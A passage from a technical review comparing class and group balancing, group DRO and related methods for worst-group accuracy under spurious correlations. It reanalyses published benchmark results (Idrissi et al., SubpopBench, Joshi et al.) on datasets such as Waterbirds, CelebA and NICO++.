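Selecting models by average accuracy lowered every method's worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points. The best method that used group labels in training and the best one that didn't differed by only 4.3 points. ERM selected with group labels (73.5%) beat group DRO selected without them (65.6%). Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for model selection and less for training.

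Someone with group labels for the training set would rarely have to select a group DRO model without them, because they could set aside some of those examples for validation. The drops also measure only the effect of selecting models by average accuracy. Selecting by worst-class accuracy needs no group labels either, and it worked well for LaBonte and colleagues.

### Weak regularisation and running time

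With weak regularisation, subsampling by group lost only 1.5 points and finished seven points ahead of group DRO. The other methods lost between 6.5 and 12 points. Some of each loss may come from having fewer models to choose from, since the smallest weight decay was one of five values searched. But subsampling by group had the same restriction and lost little.

The training curves also fit the theory of why the effect of example weights fades in networks that fit all their training data. Upsampling and group DRO reached their best worst-group accuracy early and then declined, while subsampling by group stayed more stable over long runs. Because subsampling is more stable and faster, Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first.

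The speed advantage depends on which methods are compared. Just Train Twice takes about twice as long per epoch as upsampling by class. Group DRO takes no longer than ERM and only six minutes longer than upsampling by group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports that a group DRO epoch was only slightly slower than an ERM epoch. Subsampling is therefore the only balancing method that saves much time over group DRO.

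### ERM did far better than in earlier studies

The largest departure from earlier work is the performance of ERM. The table compares its worst-group accuracy in three studies.

| ERM in | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard regularisation | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, tuned by worst-group accuracy | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, tuned by worst-group accuracy | 72.6% | 47.2% |
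| Idrissi and colleagues, tuned by worst-group accuracy | 85.5% | 79.7% |

The benefit of a robust method is its lead over ERM. Group DRO led tuned ERM by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA in the 2019 experiments, but by 2 and 7 in the 2021 comparison. Group DRO's scores fell by only 4 and 2 points, so most of the change came from higher ERM scores. Liu and colleagues had reported that Just Train Twice improved on ERM by an average of 16.2 points across the four datasets, but in the 2021 comparison the improvement was 0.6.

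The two earlier studies also selected by worst-group accuracy, so this cannot be the only reason for ERM's high scores. Strong weight decay cannot be the only reason either. The five best ERM combinations on CelebA all used a weight decay of 0.1, but Sagawa and colleagues had also tried 0.1 there and reached only 37.8%. The wider search over learning rates, batch sizes and stopping points may have mattered. On Waterbirds, for instance, the best ERM run used batches of four images and stopped after about 257 epochs. Idrissi and colleagues did not vary these settings one at a time, so the cause remains unclear.

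Later studies have often reported much lower scores for ERM. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues again reported less than 50% on CelebA in 2022, and *Elastic Representation* (2025) reports 78.9% and 44.8% for ERM with weight decay on two benchmarks. A result near 80% on CelebA is therefore evidence of what ERM can achieve after an extensive search with group labels, but a poor guide to the results of ordinary training. The results table also gives only worst-group accuracy, so it does not show how much average accuracy the chosen models lost.

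Weak baselines have been a problem in related work too. Bell and colleagues note that in 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for generalising to new kinds of data and found well-tuned ERM surprisingly robust. *Contextures* (2025) describes another large study, in which researchers found reweighting no better than ERM on most real datasets and attributed earlier successes to poorly tuned ERM.

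### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

With five runs per method, the significance test could easily miss a difference of a few points. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for group DRO's lead over subsampling by group, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Dataset | Group DRO's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1.3 points | −1.5 to 4.1 |
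| Waterbirds | −2.0 points | −6.2 to 2.2 |
| MultiNLI | 9.1 points | 8.0 to 10.2 |
| CivilComments | −1.9 points | −3.8 to 0.0 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO could be anywhere from two points better to six points worse than balancing. Narrowing that interval to ±1.5 points would take more than 20 runs of each method. Still, the data rule out a large advantage for group DRO on these three datasets, at least as Idrissi and colleagues tuned it. Balancing is therefore a sensible first choice, but showing that the two methods perform equally would require a stated margin and enough runs to show that the difference falls within it.

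The intervals cover only the variation between runs of the chosen settings. They leave out the error from small test groups, such as CelebA's 180 blond men, and any luck in the search for those settings.

MultiNLI gives an idea of how much that luck can matter. Its classes are almost equal in size, so subsampling by class removes only 309 of 206,175 training pairs and should perform like ERM. But it scored 2.7 points lower than ERM, a gap of more than three standard errors by the calculation used for the table. The two methods also ended up with different weight decays and batch sizes. If nearly identical methods can differ by almost three points after 50 trials each, the remaining leads on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments are too small to rank the best methods.

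### Four datasets with known groups

The comparison used two network architectures, both from before 2019, and four datasets. In each dataset, the researchers knew the spurious attribute beforehand and had labels for it. Idrissi and colleagues ask whether these benchmarks represent a real problem, and they limit their conclusion to cases where the spurious correlation is present in a large majority of the data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness to changes in the source of data, also cites the finding narrowly, as applying to common benchmarks with imbalanced classes or groups.

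The choice of groups can also affect whether either approach helps. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested group DRO and resampling with different ways of dividing four datasets into groups. Some divisions improved fairness over the baseline, while others lowered worst-group accuracy and widened the gap between the best and worst groups. The 2021 comparison used one established division per dataset for training, so it can't show how balancing and group DRO compare with the wrong groups.

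## Comparisons since 2021: more datasets, several shortcuts and newer models

Two benchmarks from 2023 tested balancing on more than the four datasets of the 2021 comparison. For SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained over 5,000 models to compare eight methods with ERM, including on tasks with more classes and groups. Both teams tried 16 random combinations of settings per method, while the 2021 comparison tried 50, and ran the chosen combinations with three random seeds.

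### Balancing without group labels

SubpopBench covers four kinds of shift between training and testing: spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance and what Yang and colleagues call attribute generalisation, where some attribute values appear only in testing. A dataset can have several of these at once. The new datasets include MetaShift (cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors), MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert (chest X-rays with the patient's race and sex as attributes), and ImageNetBG (objects whose backgrounds change in testing).

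The spurious correlations in the other datasets are mostly much weaker than the one in Waterbirds. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.87 between label and attribute in Waterbirds. The next highest values are 0.41 for MetaShift, 0.32 for a dataset of X-rays from two hospitals, and 0.31 for CelebA.

For the main results, Yang and colleagues withheld all group labels, even for validation. Methods that need group labels used class labels instead, so group DRO minimised the loss of the worst class. The table gives worst-group test accuracy. The last column shows results for retraining the last layer with class-balanced sampling.

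| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM | Upsampling by class | Upweighting by class | DRO by class | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Correlation, attribute, class | 69.1% | 70.0% | 71.9% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| CelebA | Correlation, class | 57.6% | 74.1% | 69.6% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| MetaShift | Correlation | 82.1% | 81.0% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute | 66.4% | 66.8% | 64.2% | 64.1% | 65.4% |
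| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute | 68.6% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| CivilComments | Attribute, class | 63.2% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| CheXpert | Attribute, class | 41.7% | 74.3% | 73.7% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| ImageNetBG | Missing attribute values | 76.8% | 77.7% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| NICO++ | Attribute, class, missing values | 35.0% | 30.6% | 25.0% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| Average | | 62.3% | 67.0% | 65.6% | 66.6% | 68.5% |

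The table leaves out three datasets because their published figures are inconsistent. For example, ERM's worst-group accuracy on the X-rays from two hospitals is 0.0% in one published table and 50.1% in another.

Upsampling by class and DRO by class have almost the same average, which agrees with the 2021 finding. Just Train Twice averages 61.2%, slightly below ERM. Nearly all of the benefit of upsampling by class comes from two datasets. It gains 32.6 points on CheXpert, where one class makes up about 90% of the examples, and 16.5 on CelebA. Averaged over the other seven datasets, it does slightly worse than ERM.

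Datasets with equal class sizes give some idea of how much noise there is. On ImageNetBG, upweighting by class therefore gives every example a weight of 1 and scores exactly the same as ERM. Upsampling also has no class imbalance to correct on these datasets, but it scores 0.9 points higher than ERM on ImageNetBG and 3.7 points higher on Living17.

Yang and colleagues also applied balancing separately to the training of the features and of the last layer. Balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average on datasets where spurious correlation was the main shift, and by 11.9 points where class imbalance was. It made no difference for attribute imbalance and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when attribute values were missing from training. Balancing the feature training helped only with attribute imbalance, by 1.1 points. They conclude that features learned by ERM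 are not good enough for every kind of shift, although a gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence for this.

### Balancing with group labels

When group labels are available for training, both forms of balancing can use the groups directly. The next table covers the ten datasets with labelled attributes. In MIMICNotes, the task is to predict from clinical notes whether a patient will die, and the attribute is sex. In CXRMultisite, the dataset of X-rays from two hospitals, 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients come from the other.

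| Dataset | ERM | Upsampling by group | Upweighting by group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 77.7% | 86.9% | 78.6% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 87.4% | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 82.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| CXRMultisite | 0.0% | 1.1% | 19.4% | 19.3% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 72.3% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9% | 71.9% | 71.6% | 74.4% |
| MIMICNotes | 18.7% | 68.0% | 60.5% | 72.6% |
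| CivilComments | 63.7% | 73.3% | 72.5% | 70.6% |
| CheXpert | 50.2% | 75.3% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| NICO++ | 37.6% | 40.0% | 41.9% | 37.8% |
| Average | 52.0% | 65.3% | 67.3% | 67.8% |

On average, group DRO and upweighting score within half a point of each other. Group DRO beats both forms of balancing on MultiNLI, MIMIC-CXR and MIMICNotes, none of which Yang and colleagues list as having a spurious correlation. Upweighting does at least as well as group DRO on the four datasets they do list, which are the first four in the table. The CXRMultisite results are weak evidence about which method is better, because both methods misclassify most of the worst group and their scores vary by 8 to 14 points between runs.

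These scores are optimistic because Yang and colleagues selected the models in this experiment by worst-group accuracy on the test set. The comparison may also disadvantage group DRO, because the published hyperparameter search covers its step size, the learning rate and the batch size, but not weight decay. Sagawa and colleagues did tune weight decay, and their group DRO model reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, against 78.6% here.

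Balanced last-layer retraining had the highest scores on the standard image benchmarks Waterbirds (91.0%) and CelebA (90.4%). But it did worse than ERM on MIMICNotes (6.7%) and NICO++ (23.7%), so it isn't a safe default for every dataset.

### Choosing a model by its worst class

The 2021 comparison found that selecting models by average accuracy greatly reduces worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues looked for a better criterion that doesn't need group labels. For many trained models, they used each criterion to pick a stopping point and compared it with the one that gave the highest worst-group test accuracy.

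| Criterion on validation data | Average loss over 12 datasets | CelebA | CheXpert | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 2.4 points | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 3.4 points | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Overall accuracy | 10.2 points | 18.6 | 30.9 | 7.2 |

Worst-class accuracy was the best of 14 selection criteria on ten of the twelve datasets, including one tie. In the comparison of whole methods, which also involved choosing hyperparameters, using worst-class instead of worst-group validation accuracy lowered performance by less than 2 points on average.

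This criterion works when the worst group does badly mainly because it belongs to a neglected class, but less well when the group is rare within its class. The CelebA validation set has 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men. A model that recognises 90% of the women and 40% of the men gets 87.0% of the blond class right, while one that recognises 86% and 80% gets 85.6%. If both models do better on people who are not blond, selecting by worst-class accuracy picks the first, which fails on most blond men. Waterbirds avoids this problem because its validation groups are equal in size within each class, so the small loss there is not a good guide to practice.

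### More true cases found, more false alarms

In Yang and colleagues' results, the loss of precision that goes with higher worst-group accuracy usually came with poorer calibration. Calibration error is the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Their results also include AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off for a positive prediction. The models in this table had group labels for training.

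| Dataset and method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Lowest class precision | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 69.1% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 12.9% | 91.0% |
| Waterbirds, upweighting by group | 86.9% | 91.8% | 77.5% | 7.0% | 95.8% |
| CelebA, ERM | 62.6% | 95.1% | 76.4% | 3.3% | 98.4% |
| CelebA, upweighting by group | 89.7% | 91.9% | 63.2% | 7.9% | 98.0% |
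| MIMICNotes, ERM | 18.7% | 91.1% | 63.1% | 2.1% | 85.3% |
| MIMICNotes, upweighting by group | 60.5% | 84.8% | 34.8% | 14.1% | 85.2% |
| MIMICNotes, group DRO | 72.6% | 76.1% | 25.7% | 22.2% | 85.0% |

On MIMICNotes, worst-group accuracy more than tripled while AUROC stayed the same. Balancing and group DRO seem to have made the classifier more likely to predict death without making it better at ranking patients by risk. Lowering the ERM model's cut-off for predicting death might have achieved much the same. Group DRO's lead over upweighting also looks less impressive because it came with lower precision, and about three quarters of the patients it predicted would die survived. This reading is not certain, because AUROC over all patients could hide a change within one sex.

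Waterbirds is an exception to the trade-off. Upweighting improved every measure there, probably because birds on mismatched backgrounds are rare in training but make up half of the test set. In CelebA, blond men are as rare in testing as in training, so recognising them adds little to the balanced classifier's overall performance, and its extra false alarms reduce it.

### More groups and more classes

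Joshi and colleagues tested whether the same methods work beyond two classes and four groups, and built two new datasets, SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun. The classes in SpuCoAnimals are waterbirds, landbirds, small dogs and big dogs, and each usually appears in one kind of setting. SpuCoSun has four kinds of scene, such as residential or recreational, with generated images of objects added. For each kind of scene, one kind of object appears in 98.5% of the training images, and each of the other three kinds appears in 0.5%. UrbanCars, an existing dataset of car photographs, has two spurious attributes, the background and an object near the car.

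All the methods in the table had group labels for validation. Progressive data expansion, shown in the last column, first trains on a small group-balanced subset and then gradually adds random parts of the remaining data.

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | ERM | Just Train Twice | Upsampling by group | Group DRO | Progressive data expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 80.1% | 83.1% | 88.1% | 85.7% | 90.3% |
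| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 78.7% | 81.5% | 88.6% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 56.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 39.0% | 57.4% | 69.9% | 67.1% | 70.1% |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 29.3% | 55.8% | 69.9% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Average | | | 56.8% | 69.2% | 79.8% | 77.3% | 80.7% |

In Joshi and colleagues' table, balancing beats group DRO by 2.4 to 4.4 points on four of the five datasets and trails it by 0.8 points on CelebA, although they write that balancing won on all five. Each lead is weak evidence alone. UrbanCars, for example, has only 125 test images per group, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 3.6 points. Still, group DRO shows no sign of gaining an advantage as tasks become more complicated. Progressive data expansion beats simple balancing on four of the five datasets, though only by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

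Joshi and colleagues found that group DRO's final weights on SpuCoSun differed greatly between minority groups of the same size within the same class. The researchers suggest that the network overfitted to whichever minority group received the most weight. This cannot happen in Waterbirds, where each class has only one minority group.

Joshi and colleagues also report that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grows almost linearly with the number of groups. This is true of the average over all methods but not of balancing, where the gap was 10.1 points on UrbanCars and 9.2 on both SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, although SpuCoSun has twice as many groups. The datasets differ in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that a controlled comparison is impossible.

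Balancing can reduce average accuracy much more on these harder tasks. Average accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.5% on Waterbirds, but from 96.0% to 79.1% on SpuCoSun. Joshi and colleagues argue that the choice of which minority images to repeat matters more when there are more classes, because the network depends on those images to learn what distinguishes the classes.

The 2021 comparison reported a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% for ERM on CelebA but did not report its average accuracy. Joshi and colleagues reached a similar worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, but their model's average accuracy was only 83.4%, less than the 85.1% from always answering "not blond". Balancing by group had a higher worst-group accuracy and an average accuracy of 91.1%. If the 2021 model's average accuracy was similarly low, ERM was less competitive than its worst-group accuracy suggested.

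### Shortcuts that networks learn late

Joshi and colleagues made two versions of SpuCoSun to test the assumption, behind Just Train Twice and similar methods, that a network learns the shortcut before the exceptions. In the fast version, objects in the same category look similar; for example, sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, sports equipment can be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, so networks take longer to learn the category. Networks still learn the objects before the scenes in both versions.

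| Method | Group labels for training | Fast shortcut | Slow shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | No | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Upsampling by group | Yes | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 64.7% | 65.5% |

SPARE clusters the images in each class by the network's outputs early in training, then samples the clusters equally. It did slightly better than balancing with the true groups on the fast shortcut, but 7.7 points worse on the slow one, where Just Train Twice was 14.1 points worse than balancing. The early network already relied partly on the scene, so it classified more minority images correctly, and the methods mistook those images for majority images. Environment inference was 4 points worse than balancing on the slow shortcut.

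Inferring groups also makes tuning take more computation, because each choice of first-stage settings requires inferring the groups again and training a new network. Joshi and colleagues estimate that tuning these methods takes about 100 times as much computation as tuning others. They suggest checking the inferred groups on a labelled validation set, because their accuracy correlated with the final worst-group accuracy. Tuning matters for every method they tested. On average, the worst settings within the recommended ranges reached no more than 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best settings.

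### Two shortcuts in one photograph

Balancing removes the correlation only for labelled attributes. In UrbanCars, the background and the nearby object each match the label in 95% of the training images. Their combinations make up the following shares of each class.

| Background and object | Original share | After balancing by background | After balancing by all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the label | 90.25% | 47.5% | 25% |
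| Only the background matches | 4.75% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Only the object matches | 4.75% | 47.5% | 25% |
| Neither matches | 0.25% | 2.5% | 25% |

Balancing by background makes the background match the label half the time, but the object still matches the label 95% of the time. The network can no longer use the background to lower its training loss, so the object becomes the easiest remaining shortcut.

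Zhiheng Li and colleagues introduced UrbanCars in 2023 to study this problem. According to Joshi and colleagues, every method tested in that study had poor worst-group accuracy, and improving accuracy on the minority groups for one attribute often reduced it on the minority groups for the other. Joshi and colleagues then tuned the methods more carefully and improved worst-group accuracy by 23% on average and by up to 37%, so much of the earlier failure came from poor settings. But their validation data had labels for both attributes, so such tuning would not help with a shortcut that nobody had noticed.

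### Groups with no training examples

Labelling more attributes creates a different problem. With $k$ classes and $m$ attributes that each have two values, the number of groups is $k\cdot2^m$. Suppose each attribute disagrees with the label in a share $r$ of the examples, independently of the others. In a class with $n_y$ examples, the expected size of the group in which every attribute disagrees is

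$$n_y\,r^m$$

For two classes of 4,000 images, about the size of those in UrbanCars, and $r=5\%$, this gives the following.

| Attributes | Groups | Expected images in the rarest group of each class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.025 |

UrbanCars has about ten images in each of its two rarest groups. Subsampling by group would keep only 80 of its 7,989 images. Upweighting by group would keep all of them, but its effective sample size would be about 290. With a third attribute, each of the rarest groups would have a 61% chance of being empty. For an empty group, the balancing weight $n/(m\,n_g)$, where $m$ now stands for the number of groups, would require dividing by zero, and upsampling would have no images to draw.

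One alternative is to balance each attribute separately without requiring every combination. But if the UrbanCars images in which neither the background nor the object matches the car type were missing, this would leave 90% of the data unused. The background and the object could each match the car type half the time only if all the weight went to images in which exactly one of them does.

NICO++ is a larger dataset, with 60 classes and six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light, which make 360 groups. Yang and colleagues kept every group with fewer than 75 examples out of the training set and used those groups only for validation and testing. Even with group labels, upweighting reached only 41.9% worst-group accuracy and group DRO 37.8%, compared with 37.6% for ERM.

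Such small differences mean little here, because with hundreds of groups, worst-group accuracy can depend on a handful of photographs. The test set was supposed to have 50 images per group, but upweighting without group labels scored exactly 25.0% in all three runs, which would require getting 12.5 of 50 images right. The group that determined the score must therefore have had a different size, and the identical results suggest that it was very small.

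### Discarding data at random

Subsampling by group can work well with very little data, but not every small subset does. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied coresets, which are small subsets chosen to train a model almost as well as the full dataset. They trained networks for the same number of steps regardless of subset size.

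As random subsets of Waterbirds became smaller, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. On average, a random tenth of the training set contains only 5.6 images of waterbirds on land. A balanced subset of the same size could keep all 56 of these images and about 141 from each of the other three groups. Dharmasiri and colleagues use random group-balanced subsets as an upper bound for methods that know only the class labels.

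Most coreset methods score each example by difficulty and keep the hardest, the easiest or those in between. Scores based on a trained network's errors or uncertainty tended to identify minority examples, much as Just Train Twice does. Keeping the easiest examples by such a score can therefore accidentally remove most of a minority group. Scores based on distances between image features carried less risk on more realistic datasets, because they were almost unrelated to group. On UrbanCars, with the nearby object as the spurious attribute, ranking images by distance from their class centre found minority images with an average precision of 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for a random order.

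Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that choosing difficult examples could weaken the spurious correlation in the subset without reliably making the trained network more robust. Networks trained on different 10% subsets could have similar average accuracies but very different worst-group accuracies, so checking only average accuracy could miss poor performance on the worst group.

### Larger pretraining datasets

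The main experiments in both benchmarks used ResNet-50 for images, and SubpopBench used BERT for text. Yang and colleagues also compared image networks with different pretraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before and after balanced last-layer retraining, with group labels available. ViT, or vision transformer, is a newer design than ResNet. CLIP networks learn by matching images with their captions.

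| Network | Pretraining data | ERM | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million labelled photographs | 76.5% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 14 million labelled photographs | 74.5% | 90.2% |
| ViT | 1.2 million labelled photographs | 51.2% | 80.4% |
| ViT | 14 million labelled photographs | 69.9% | 87.2% |
| ViT | 3.6 billion photographs with hashtags | 82.7% | 87.5% |
| CLIP | 400 million captioned images | 40.4% | 78.2% |
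| CLIP | 2.3 billion captioned images | 39.6% | 75.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that larger pretraining datasets improve worst-group accuracy. This is true of the vision transformers trained on labels or hashtags, but the two CLIP networks had the lowest ERM scores in the table despite their huge datasets. The kind of pretraining therefore matters as well as its scale.

On Waterbirds, balanced retraining helped every network, including the one pretrained on 3.6 billion photographs. It also made the choice of network less important, narrowing the range of scores from 43 points under ERM to 15. But Waterbirds is a favourable case for this method. On CheXpert, no network exceeded 75% after retraining, and on NICO++ retraining often lowered worst-group accuracy.

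There is less evidence for language models. On CivilComments, balanced last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 66.2% to 69.7% for BERT and from 63.1% to 68.2% for RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining. GPT-2, which was trained to generate text, rose from only 14.7% with ERM to 51.9% after retraining. These results support balancing as a remedy for older text classifiers, but the models date from 2018 and 2019, so the results can't settle how well balancing works when fine-tuning the much larger language models now in use.
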